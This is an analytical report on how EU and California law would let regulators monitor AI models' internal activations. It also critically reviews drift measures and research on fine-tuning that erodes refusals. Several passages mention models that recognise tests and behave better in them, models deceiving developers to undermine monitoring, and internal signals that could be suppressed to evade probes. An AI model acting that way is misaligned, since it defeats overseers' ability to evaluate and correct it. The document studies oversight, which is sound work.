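The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

The start date of the monitoring duty is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a tracker of technology law, gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which Articles 72 and 73 began to apply to Annex I products. This is plausible on a literal reading, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that a provider must monitor for. Until those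 sections apply, a provider has no requirements to check its system against, and it is hard to see what an authority could enforce.

Many systems will also be exempt for longer. If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to that system only once its design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. If a private clinic bought a triage assistant in 2029 that had been on sale since November 2027, the assistant's provider might have no duty under Article 72 to monitor it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

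Because of the exemption, providers will argue about what counts as a significant change. Suppose the company behind the triage assistant replaces its language model with a newer version and changes nothing else. The screens look the same to a nurse, but the part that interprets a patient's symptoms is new. Comparing the two versions' representation geometry could not settle the legal question, because the Act doesn't specify how much it must differ for the design to count as changed.

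The Omnibus also weakened the tool the EU could have used to standardise monitoring. Every provider needs a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to set a template for this plan in an implementing act, which is binding. The European Parliament and Council replaced that power with a duty to publish guidance by 2 September 2027. The guidance will include a template, but recital 41 describes it as voluntary and lists flexibility for providers among the reasons for the change.

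A binding template would have been the obvious place to require internal measurements, or any common measurement. The Commission can still recommend them in its guidance, but providers can legally ignore the recommendation. Providers of Annex III systems will also have little time to use the guidance, which is due only three months before their main obligations begin. Companies that already run a monitoring system under product safety law can add the AI elements to it, so plans will probably differ considerably between sectors.

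Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes early detection of risks as one of its aims. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of fundamental rights. If a probe starts to fire twice as often, the change is not an incident under this definition, even if it was an early warning. The provider can investigate it privately and need not report it until harm occurs.

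### What national authorities can obtain

Outside the areas reserved for the AI Office, national market surveillance authorities, which also check toys, machines and medical devices, enforce the rules on high-risk systems. Article 74 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with definitions added, gives them full access to a provider's documentation and to the datasets used in training, validation and testing. Access can be remote, through an API or other tools, but must be limited to what the authority needs for its tasks.

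An authority can obtain source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements, and it must already have tried audits and tests based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The authority must keep what it learns confidential.

Source code reveals much less about a neural network than about a conventional program, whose behaviour programmers wrote into the code. A network's code describes how many layers there are and how to multiply the vectors, but two models that run on identical code can behave quite differently because they learned different weights. An authority that successfully argued for access to the source code under Article 74 would still need the weights to compute any activations, or a provider willing to run the model and save them.

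Article 74 of the EU AI Act mentions neither a model's weights nor its activations. An authority could argue that activations count as documentation, but only if the provider has saved them. Authorities also have general powers under the EU's older law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, including the power to demand technical information about a product and to take samples apart for evidence. These powers might let an authority examine a system whose weights are in the product itself, such as one that runs entirely on a hospital's own computers. They are less useful against a system that sends each question to a model in a distant data centre, because the authority's sample does not contain the model. Business secrecy may also limit these powers.

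### The AI Office and companies' own products

The Omnibus moved supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. A typical example is a model company's own chatbot. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include products under Annex I and critical infrastructure.

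For these systems, the AI Office has all the powers of a national authority and others besides. Under the new Article 75a, it can order a company to provide "access to, and explanations relating to," its AI systems. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, and ask staff for explanations. If a company resists, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover.

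An order for "access" to a system is not limited to source code. Officials can also question staff, so they could ask an engineer what a given probe detects. Article 75a also lets the AI Office use these powers before opening an investigation, and appoint outside experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance. This is closer to continuing supervision than a rule that allows access for one evaluation. But the wording does not specify what access includes, so the AI Office would have to request activations explicitly in each order if it wanted them.

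Activations are not normally saved, so an inspector who arrives a week after a failure will find none. The AI Office can also order a company to retain all data that the Office considers necessary to assess compliance, but it is debatable whether a company can "retain" activations that exist for a fraction of a second and that it never intended to store. A company could say that the order obliges it to keep existing records, not to create new ones. The AI Office could answer that the activations exist in the computer's memory and that the company chooses to delete them. An order to keep the probe scores, if the company already computes them, would avoid this dispute, and the scores would take up far less space.

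The AI Office may have plenty of power but few duties to enforce with it. Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems, so Article 72 does not apply to them. The AI Office can still check whether they comply with the Act's bans and transparency rules, such as the new ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Those rules concern what a system produces, so an inspector can usually test compliance without looking inside the model.

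A settlement may be the most practical way to make internal monitoring mandatory. During proceedings, a company can offer commitments to ensure that it complies with the Act, and the AI Office can make them binding under the new Article 75b. For example, if an investigation found that a chatbot's filters repeatedly missed one kind of prohibited image, the company might offer to run a probe for it on every request, keep the false alarm rate below an agreed level, and send the AI Office monthly results. If the AI Office made these commitments binding, the company could be fined for breaking them. They would apply only to that company, but it and the AI Office could choose a measurement suited to its model without waiting for a general standard.

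### Opening a general-purpose model

To check the models themselves, the European Commission can start by using *Article 91* of the EU AI Act to require a provider to hand over the technical documentation it must already keep under the Act, along with any additional information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, the information the Commission wants, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

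Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request internal readings that a company has already taken, if the Commission needs them to assess compliance. For example, if Anthropic can calculate how often a model's activations suggested that it recognised a test, the Commission can ask for the figure, the method behind it and the share of ambiguous cases. Article 91 is a weaker basis for making a company take readings that it has never taken, because it covers information, and a company without probes could truthfully answer that it has none.

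The European Commission's *Article 92* goes further and lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board of member state representatives. The Office may do this to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

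On its own, that phrase might let a company count an API account as access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) closes most of this gap. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Article 2 of the regulation requires the Commission to specify in each decision which technical means, tools and components the provider must make available, and by when. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. It may include APIs, internal access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model".

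The last item on the list describes activations well, though the list does not use the word, since a probe inspects a model's state and steering modifies it. With this access, an evaluator could take another company's model, reduce the activations that represent being tested, as Anthropic did in Claude Opus 4.6, and see whether the model behaves worse.

The regulation does not define "system state", so a provider might argue that it means only the software around the model, such as the stored conversation, the hidden instructions or the settings of a filter. But the list also includes the weights, and an evaluator could use them to record the activations anyway. The access may also include every level that the provider's own employees have, so a company whose researchers study activations would struggle to justify refusing the same to the Commission's experts. Providers must also ensure that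 no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

Under the regulation, a decision may also set minimum requirements for the speed of access and the volume of requests it can handle. For readings of a model's internal states, these details determine whether an evaluation is feasible. In a model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,000 numbers, saving one vector per layer means storing 480,000 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, a conversation of 1,000 tokens takes up about a gigabyte, and 10,000 such conversations take up about ten terabytes. If the evaluators need only one layer, the total falls to about 160 gigabytes. They could also run their probe on the provider's servers and take away only the scores. A decision that demanded "all activations" would be slow to carry out and easy to challenge as disproportionate.

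The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could train its next model on the test questions, or learn from the evaluators' probes which internal signals to suppress. Evaluators who work on the provider's own servers still have to trust that it has switched the logging off.

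The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the work. It can select them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, by public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not disqualify an expert for every past contract. Still, the independence check could limit the choice of experts for internal readings, because many of the people who know how to train and check a probe on a large model work for the companies or have recently worked with them. Providers can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

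### One evaluation or a standing feed

These powers would allow a thorough inspection of a model's internal states, but they are less suited to permanent monitoring. Article 92 grants access only for an evaluation, which must have one of the two grounds and a stated purpose. The decision sets a deadline for providing access but no date for ending it. The regulation does not limit the length of an evaluation, so one could last for months or span an update to the model. However, the longer it lasted, the harder it would be to defend access as appropriate to the original objectives. Officials who wanted to monitor a model simply in case something went wrong would have no such objective to cite.

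The regulation does provide for live data, in an article about transmitting documents. When a provider shares information in real or near-real time, through an API or an equivalent, the Commission decides the method and duration. It may first invite the provider to propose another method. This resembles the feed that El Bairi and Hodgkin want, and it means that the Commission expected to receive some information as a stream.

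But the article only governs how a provider sends information it is already required to share. The Commission would still need a request under Article 91 or an evaluation under Article 92 as its legal basis, and a duration implies an end. The most likely lawful version is therefore a temporary stream. For example, while investigating whether a model had started to deceive users after an update, the Commission might receive hourly totals from a deception probe for six weeks. A feed that ran for the lifetime of every large model would probably need new legislation.

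A stream of data from real conversations would also raise data protection questions that evaluators can avoid by running their own prompts, which contain no user's words. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Omnibus, EU privacy law continues to apply to personal data processed under the Act. A new provision, Article 4a, allows companies to process sensitive personal data, such as political opinions, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. A probe that infers whether each user is conservative or liberal, in order to check whether the model treats them differently, might qualify. One condition is that no other party receives or can access the data, so a company relying on Article 4a could not pass individual scores on to a regulator, although it could presumably report totals from which nobody could identify a user.

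The Commission can order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs evidence that appears on its face to show an infringement, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A probe score might contribute to that evidence, but the Commission would still have to connect a bad reading to a breach of the law. The scheme on the Futurium forum would instead let an official or compliance officer suspend a system as soon as they saw an alarm.

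If the Commission wants to impose a fine, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing. Its answer can run to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can examine the Commission's file, subject to confidentiality terms and some exceptions. If the case rested on a probe, they would no doubt ask for the examples used to train it and try to show that it detects something else.

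### What companies promise under the Code of Practice

The Act's duties for the most capable models are broad, and a voluntary code describes one way to meet them. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code's part on severe risks, the *Safety & Security Chapter* (the Future of Life Institute has a copy with translations). The chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies.

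Companies that sign the Code promise to assess systemic risks continuously throughout a model's life. They promise to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose themselves, which they might define by elapsed time, amount of training or number of people with access. They also promise to monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. If the results give cause for concern, they are to assess the model more deeply, up to repeating the full pre-release assessment.

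Under the Code, outsiders studying a released model can expect to see its chain of thought, but its activations are available mainly to the teams that evaluate it for the company. Appendix 3.4 lists activations and gradients among the things model evaluation teams should have access to, "as appropriate". Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, commits companies to giving independent outside evaluators access to certain versions of a model and to its chain of thought, but does not mention activations.

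The Code's most frequent checks are its lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, which the text expressly exempts from Appendix 3. A signatory could take internal readings during its full assessment, release the model, and then rely on automated output tests until something triggered another full assessment. This is a reasonable way to save effort if models change little between assessments. It is less reassuring if a model might behave well in tests it recognises, because the routine checks would then be the most likely to miss the problem.

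In the Code's preamble, signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least the state of the art in assessing and reducing systemic risk. If several large companies began routinely monitoring activations, the AI Office could argue that a signatory without such a monitor had fallen behind the state of the art. The argument would require evidence that the monitors work, since a method can be new and fashionable without being the best available. It would also have limited force against companies that never signed. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, noting that such codes have limited legal effect.

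### Models that a company never releases

The phrase "post-market monitoring" leaves out models that never reach the market. The Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. A company that trains a model and uses it only to write its own software does not clearly meet that definition. Recital 97 supports this reading by excluding models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the company is not the model's provider, the Commission has no clear basis under Article 92 for demanding access to the model.

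The rules for systems are slightly wider, because a company puts a system into service when it starts using the system itself. An employer that builds its own recruitment tool therefore cannot avoid Article 72 by keeping the tool in-house. But an assistant that writes and tests code for its developer's engineers would fall outside the duty to monitor, because this is not normally a high-risk use.

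The Code partly covers unreleased models. Its lifecycle begins during development, and a signatory's risk framework must account for models it is developing or using, as well as those it sells. The lighter evaluations can therefore start long before release, but the Code doesn't require the full assessment until the company is about to place the model on the market. The company could use a model internally for months before then, and if it decided never to sell the model, that deadline might never arrive.

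If the aim is to monitor internal states, it is odd for the law to exclude a developer's in-house use of its own models. The developer already has the weights, the activations and the staff who understand them. In-house use involves no customer conversations to protect, and no second company controls access to the model. Most of the practical objections to mandatory monitoring are therefore weakest for in-house use.

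As signed in September 2025, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Developers must send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

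Internal readings could be useful evidence of an incident like that, because the model would be trying to keep its written output from raising suspicion. But SB 53 does not require a developer to look for deception in a model's activations, and does not give state officials access to them. The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that checks less carefully may have fewer incidents to report.

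## Experiments on measuring change in representation geometry

None of these laws requires anyone to measure how much a model's internal states have changed, or defines what a large change would be. Researchers do have ways to measure such change. Raju (2026) argues in *The Geometric Canary* that a developer could use one of them to detect when a model's internal structure starts to degrade, before its answers get noticeably worse. The measure is simple enough to calculate by hand.

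### Turning an update into a number

Take four prompts that ask how to bake bread, make pasta, pick a lock and hot-wire a car. An engineer runs them through the old version of a model, saves the activations at one layer, and averages them over the tokens so that each prompt has a single vector. The engineer then calculates the distance between every pair of vectors, usually the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (x·y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

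Here ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x. The distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles, whatever their lengths. Four prompts give six pairs. The engineer repeats the process with the new version and ranks each set of distances from smallest to largest. The distances below are invented.

| Pair | Distance before | Rank before | Distance after | Rank after |
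|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread and pasta | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Lock and car | 0.15 | 2 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Pasta and lock | 0.40 | 3 | 0.38 | 3 |
| Bread and lock | 0.45 | 4 | 0.44 | 4 |
| Pasta and car | 0.50 | 5 | 0.60 | 6 |
| Bread and car | 0.55 | 6 | 0.52 | 5 |

Spearman's rho measures how well two rankings agree. With n pairs and no ties, it is

rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Four of the six ranks moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.886. Drift is 1 − rho, about 0.114. Researchers often write this as 11.4%, but it does not mean that 11.4% of the model has changed.

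This method compares distances within each version, so the engineer doesn't have to match entries in the old vectors with entries in the new ones. It also needs no labels. But it uses only the order of the distances and ignores their sizes, so it can miss changes that a safety team would probably want to know about. Suppose a different update halved the four distances between cooking prompts and crime prompts and left the other two unchanged. The six distances would keep their order, so drift would be zero, even though the model would now represent picking a lock as much more like baking bread.

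### CKA and Procrustes distance

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the sizes of the relationships between prompts instead of their ranks. For each version, the engineer subtracts the average vector from every prompt's vector and then multiplies the vectors together in pairs. If K_ij is the product for prompts i and j in the old version, and L_ij is the product in the new one, the common linear form is

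CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²),

with each sum running over all i and j. CKA is 1 when the two sets of products are proportional, and drift is 1 − CKA.

CKA is unaffected by rotating all the vectors together or scaling them all by the same factor. It is also barely affected by changes in directions along which the prompts differ only slightly. Suppose the old vectors vary in two independent directions, one with 90% of the variance and the other with 10%, and an update erases the smaller one. CKA is then 90/√(90² + 10²), or 0.994, so drift is 0.6%. If the erased direction had carried 1% of the variance, drift would be about 0.005%. In a companion paper, *Geometric Stability* (2026), Raju removed the largest direction from synthetic data, and CKA fell from 1.0 to 0.27. Small amounts of noise confined to the minor directions left CKA above 0.999.

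If a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests depended on a minor direction, an update could destroy that tendency with almost no effect on CKA.

Procrustes distance treats the two versions as two clouds of points. The engineer rotates one cloud until it fits the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining gap:

distance = the smallest value of ‖XR − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections R

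X and Y hold the old and new vectors, one row per prompt, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Procrustes distance is also unaffected by rotation, and researchers usually centre and rescale both sets of vectors first, which removes the effect of shifts and overall size. It downweights low-variance directions less than CKA does, so many small differences can add up to a noticeable distance.

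### The case for an alarm

The rank-based score from the worked example belongs to Raju's Shesha family of measures. *The Geometric Canary* compares this score with CKA and Procrustes in several experiments.

One experiment used 23 pairs of language models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. Nearly every pair consisted of an original model and a version that its developers had trained further to follow instructions. Raju ran the same 200 short prompts through both models in each pair: 50 statements of fact, 50 descriptions of scenes, 50 requests for explanations and 50 pieces of small talk. Shesha drift averaged 25.1%, compared with 12.8% for CKA. The gap was widest for two Llama 3.2 models. For the larger one, with 3 billion parameters, Shesha drift was 33.1%, compared with 6.3% for CKA.

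No true amount of drift exists to check either figure against, so Raju ran another experiment to connect drift with damage. It used 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector for searching or sorting text. Raju added random noise at 51 levels and recorded both the drift and how accurately a simple classifier could use the vectors to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

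With the alarm set at 5% drift, Shesha went off at a lower noise level than CKA in 19 of the 26 models, and at the same level in the other 7. Raju counted an alarm as false if accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. Shesha and CKA gave false alarms in 7.3% of cases and Procrustes in 44%, but a figure caption in the same paper gives 6.5% for Shesha and 38.7% for Procrustes. Procrustes has the higher rate in both places, but a regulator would need to find out which figures are right before writing one into a rule.

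Raju also added noise to 15 language models, stored their weights at lower precision, and inserted low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights developers often use to modify a model with little compute. Changes from the adapters were the hardest to detect. Shesha detected 90.2% of the damaging ones at a 5% false alarm rate, and Procrustes detected 85.4%.

The other half of the paper is about predicting which models will respond to steering. A version of Shesha that uses labels, such as which reviews are positive, had a correlation with steerability of between 0.89 and 0.97 across three tasks. For the version without labels, the correlation was only about 0.10 on the film reviews. A model's overall geometry can be very consistent even when the few directions that matter for a particular task are not. Raju treats this as a guide to which version to use, and drift monitoring uses the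 one without labels. But if geometry measured without labels indicates little about how a model represents something as basic as sentiment, it is a doubtful guide to how the model represents harm.

### What the comparison shows about the measures

The three measures predicted the loss of accuracy about equally well. Across the embedding models, the correlation was 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. On the 15 language models under noise, the correlations were 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903 respectively. Nearly any measure that rises with noise would have correlated highly, because more noise both moves the vectors and makes them less useful. It would be much harder to predict which of two updates had done more damage when both had moved the geometry by the same amount.

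The claims about early warning and false alarms depend on applying one threshold to scores with different scales. The averages for the embedding models show how much the scales differ.

| Noise level | Loss of accuracy | Shesha drift | CKA drift | Procrustes drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 15.4% |
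| 0.15 | 1.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 23.2% |
| 0.25 | 5.0% | 32.9% | 27.1% | 39.4% |

When the noise doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, Procrustes drift roughly doubles, while Shesha and CKA drift rise more than fourfold. The formulas make this expected. Procrustes is a distance and grows in proportion to a small disturbance, while Shesha and CKA drift are both 1 minus a similarity and grow roughly with the square of the disturbance. Procrustes drift will therefore seem exaggerated next to the other two whenever the disturbance is small. Raju attributes a 37-fold gap at one very small perturbation to noise in the minor directions, but much of it could come from this difference in scaling.

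Applying the same percentage threshold to each measure is not a fair way to compare them, because their scales differ. If Raju had set the Procrustes threshold at 15% instead of 5%, the Procrustes alarm would on average have gone off at about the same noise level as Shesha's. A CKA threshold of a little under 4% would have removed most of Shesha's lead over CKA.

A fairer comparison sets each measure's threshold separately so that all the measures have the same false alarm rate. The figures of 90.2% and 85.4% come from such a comparison. They favour Shesha, but the advantage is modest and comes from one type of change. Over all possible thresholds in that test, the measures performed almost equally, with an AUROC of 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA.

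Raju's explanation for Shesha's higher readings is also wrong, or at least incomplete. *The Geometric Canary* attributes them to CKA's insensitivity to rotation, which supposedly hides changes spread over many minor directions. Yet the Shesha drift score is just as insensitive. Rotating all the vectors together leaves the angles between them unchanged, and cosine distance depends only on those angles. In symbols, if X holds the vectors and Q is a rotation, then

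(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ,

and XXᵀ contains every product needed to calculate the cosine distances. The ranks stay the same, so the drift is zero.

The confusion may come from another measure in the same family, described in *Geometric Stability*. This measure randomly splits the entries of a single model's vectors into two halves, calculates distances from each half, and checks whether the two sets of distances agree. Rotation does affect it, because rotation mixes entries from one half into the other. The published Shesha code implements the split-half measure and the drift score as separate functions.

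Shesha's higher readings more likely come from its use of ranks. Fifty unrelated facts may all be about equally far apart, so a tiny shift in each vector could reorder hundreds of the 1,225 distances between them while hardly affecting CKA. Raju's results are compatible with this explanation, since Shesha exceeded CKA by the most on statements of fact, but nobody seems to have tested it. If it is correct, some of Shesha's extra sensitivity comes from the reordering of nearly equal distances, which may have no effect on what the model does.

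### Ordinary updates move geometry too

A 5% drift threshold would be useless for an update that adds instruction training. The smallest Shesha drift among the 23 pairs was 10.3%, so every pair would have triggered an alert, even though this training turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

The paper also mischaracterises one of the pairs, Pythia-1B and Pythia-1B-deduped. These are two base models trained separately, one on a large collection of text and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Their drift was 10.6%, slightly more than the 10.3% between a BLOOM model with 1.1 billion parameters and its instruction-tuned version. A regulator could not tell from these two numbers alone which pair involved a deliberate change in behaviour.

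Some of the drift between the other pairs may come from differences in the inputs. Raju applied each model's chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, wherever one was available. Many instruction-tuned models have a template that their base versions lack, so the two models in a pair may have received different text. The template's tokens were included in the average, and could make up a good part of it for prompts as short as "How was your day today?" A rule that required drift readings would have to specify the exact input as well as the prompts, the layer and the distance measure.

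Routine engineering can also cause false alarms. Quantisation stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. Across 16 language models, 8-bit quantisation caused average Shesha drift of 2.1%, and 4-bit quantisation caused 6.2%. Raju reports that quantisation did little damage to performance, so the 4-bit versions would often have triggered a false alarm at a 5% threshold. Raju suggests that Procrustes reacts even more strongly to quantisation because of rotations, but Procrustes removes rotation before measuring change.

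*Geometric Stability* gives a clearer example of geometry changing while performance stays nearly the same. Raju trained small image classifiers on a standard set of 100 categories, varying one setting of the training method over 15 random seeds. Average accuracy stayed between 76.96% and 78.05%, but the altered models drifted from the standard ones by 22% to 24%, as measured by CKA. These were separate training runs rather than updates to a model in use, but they show that a large measured change in geometry does not necessarily mean that a model has lost any ability.

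The choice of prompts also affects the results. Raju found that Shesha drift was 2.37 times CKA drift on statements of fact but only 1.44 times on requests for explanations, and suggests that instruction training reorganises a model's geometry less for inputs that resemble its training. A company that could choose its own prompts could therefore make its updates look small. If the regulator kept the prompts secret, it would need its own access to the activations or a trusted party to run the test. Numerical limits such as those Fields proposes have the same problem, since every reading depends on the input.

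### When fine-tuning weakens safety

Random noise is a poor substitute for the failures that worry regulators. Noise makes a model worse at everything, which its users will notice, but a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests may answer ordinary questions as well as before.

Fine-tuning can cause this by accident. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. Some were harmless, such as school maths problems, and one was openly harmful. They then sent each model 520 harmful requests and had another AI model score the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). These are some of the results for full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the model.

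| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Summaries of chats | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 instructions chosen for their resemblance to harmful data | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful material | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred maths problems made Qwen answer many harmful requests but had little effect on Llama. With LoRA, the maths problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score to 3.63 and left Llama's at 1.10, marginally below its starting point. Two of the paper's LoRA results for Llama contradict its conclusion that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. A developer cannot tell from the subject of the training data whether an update is safe.

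The geometry in this paper is that of the weights, not the activations. Imagine every weight as a coordinate, so that a model is a point in a space with billions of dimensions and fine-tuning is a path through it. Safe behaviour depends heavily on a few directions in that space and hardly at all on the rest. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of safe behaviour is approximately

loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

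where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly each direction affects the model's safe answers.

By this formula, a random change to a model with 3 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions would put only about one three-millionth of its squared length into those directions, which makes accidental damage look very unlikely. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning still reaches the sensitive directions because its path curves. The update may start with almost no component in them, but as the weights change, the direction of training changes too and can turn towards them. The distance travelled in those directions then grows with t², where t is training time, as a car's distance does under steady acceleration. The loss grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with t⁴, so doubling the training time increases the damage sixteenfold.

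The theory explains how safety could seem stable and then fail suddenly. It covers only the early part of training, and only cases where the training path curves towards the sensitive directions, so the paper's phrase "structurally inevitable" applies only to fine-tuning whose path curves this way. The experiments do not test the t⁴ law directly because measuring the curvature in a real model takes too much computation.

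The experiments do test a simpler quantity, the overlap score, which puts a compressed form of the actual change in weights into the formula above. With full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for the data that made models harmful. It failed on the 100 instructions chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. These look innocent but did almost as much damage as the bad medical advice, so they are the kind of data a developer would want a warning about. With LoRA, which many businesses use because it costs less, the score did not clearly track harm. The score also requires the weights from before and after the update, so it can give a warning before anyone has tested the new model, but not before the fine-tuning.

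Researchers can also track the activations connected with one safety behaviour. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten synthetic harmful examples and tracked a cone, or group of related directions, that the model uses when it refuses a request. As training continued, harmful prompts activated these directions less, the cone moved further from its original position, and training steps interfered more with the directions that matter for safety.

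This kind of measurement is more promising for a regulator than measuring overall drift, because it tracks a behaviour the regulator cares about. CKA could miss the loss of a direction that carries 1% of the variance, but a measure aimed at that direction would detect it. However, somebody has to find the directions first, and find them again if a new version of the model refuses in a different way. The result also comes from deliberately harmful training on a single model. To set an alarm threshold, a regulator would need to know how far the same cone moves during harmless updates.

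### What an alarm would mean to a regulator

Suppose a regulator receives a drift reading for each of 1,000 updates, and 10 of the updates are harmful. That share is an assumption, since nobody knows the real one. Raju's figures for Shesha on the adapters are a sensitivity of 90.2% and a false alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, an alarm based on Shesha would flag about 9 of the 10 harmful updates and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the 59 alarms would be correct.

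In general, if p is the share of updates that are harmful, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = s p / (s p + f (1 − p)).

If 10% of updates were harmful, about two thirds of alarms would be true, but that share would fall below 2% if only 0.1% of updates were harmful. The choice of measure has little effect by comparison. With Procrustes, which caught 85.4% of the damaging changes, the share of alarms that were true in the original example would still be about 15%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% without losing sensitivity would raise that share to almost half.

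Whether 15% is good enough depends on what an alarm leads to. If 15 companies each updated a model every month, a 5% false alarm rate would mean about nine false alarms a year. An office could easily handle nine if each led to a few days of extra testing. But the rule would be hard to defend, and would probably not last long, if each alarm suspended a product that hospitals rely on.

The analysis above is generous to the drift alarm because it borrows error rates from an experiment in which "harmful" meant a loss of accuracy in a small model. The error rates for detecting lost refusals, new deception or a hidden backdoor could be far worse. A drift alarm also needs to have some advantage over direct testing. Springer and colleagues found which of their models had become dangerous by sending them 520 harmful requests. A company could do the same after every update without examining activations.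 Measuring drift would be more valuable for changes that such a test misses, but none of these experiments measured how well it detects them.

No independent group appears to have repeated Raju's comparison. The largest models in it have 7 billion parameters, while some models with public weights have hundreds of billions. A regulator could pay for a better test on a large open model without any developer's permission. Researchers would make a hundred ordinary updates to the model and a hundred that weaken its refusals without affecting its general ability, matching the two groups by how much they change the weights. They would then check whether any drift score distinguishes the groups.

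### Drift and the monitors themselves

Drift readings have a more modest use that does not require them to reveal harm. They can indicate when a probe or classifier that reads a model's vectors may have stopped working, because it was trained on a particular version of the model and the vectors have since moved.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* tested safety classifiers that were trained on one model version's embeddings and then left unchanged. A perturbation of 0.02, equivalent to turning each vector by about one degree, reduced their AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Their average confidence fell by only 14%, and 72% of the wrong classifications were made with high confidence. An operator watching the confidence scores might not have noticed the failure.

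This effect is surprisingly large for such a small shift. Turning vectors by one degree in random directions would not normally ruin a good classifier, so the result may depend on the direction or scale of the perturbation, and other researchers should check it before anyone bases a rule on it. In Raju's embedding experiment, noise with the same nominal value of 0.02 produced a Shesha drift of 0.2% and no loss of accuracy, though the two noise scales may not match. Raju also measured accuracy by cross-validation, which normally trains the classifier on the altered vectors, whereas a deployed safety classifier keeps the weights it learned from the old ones.

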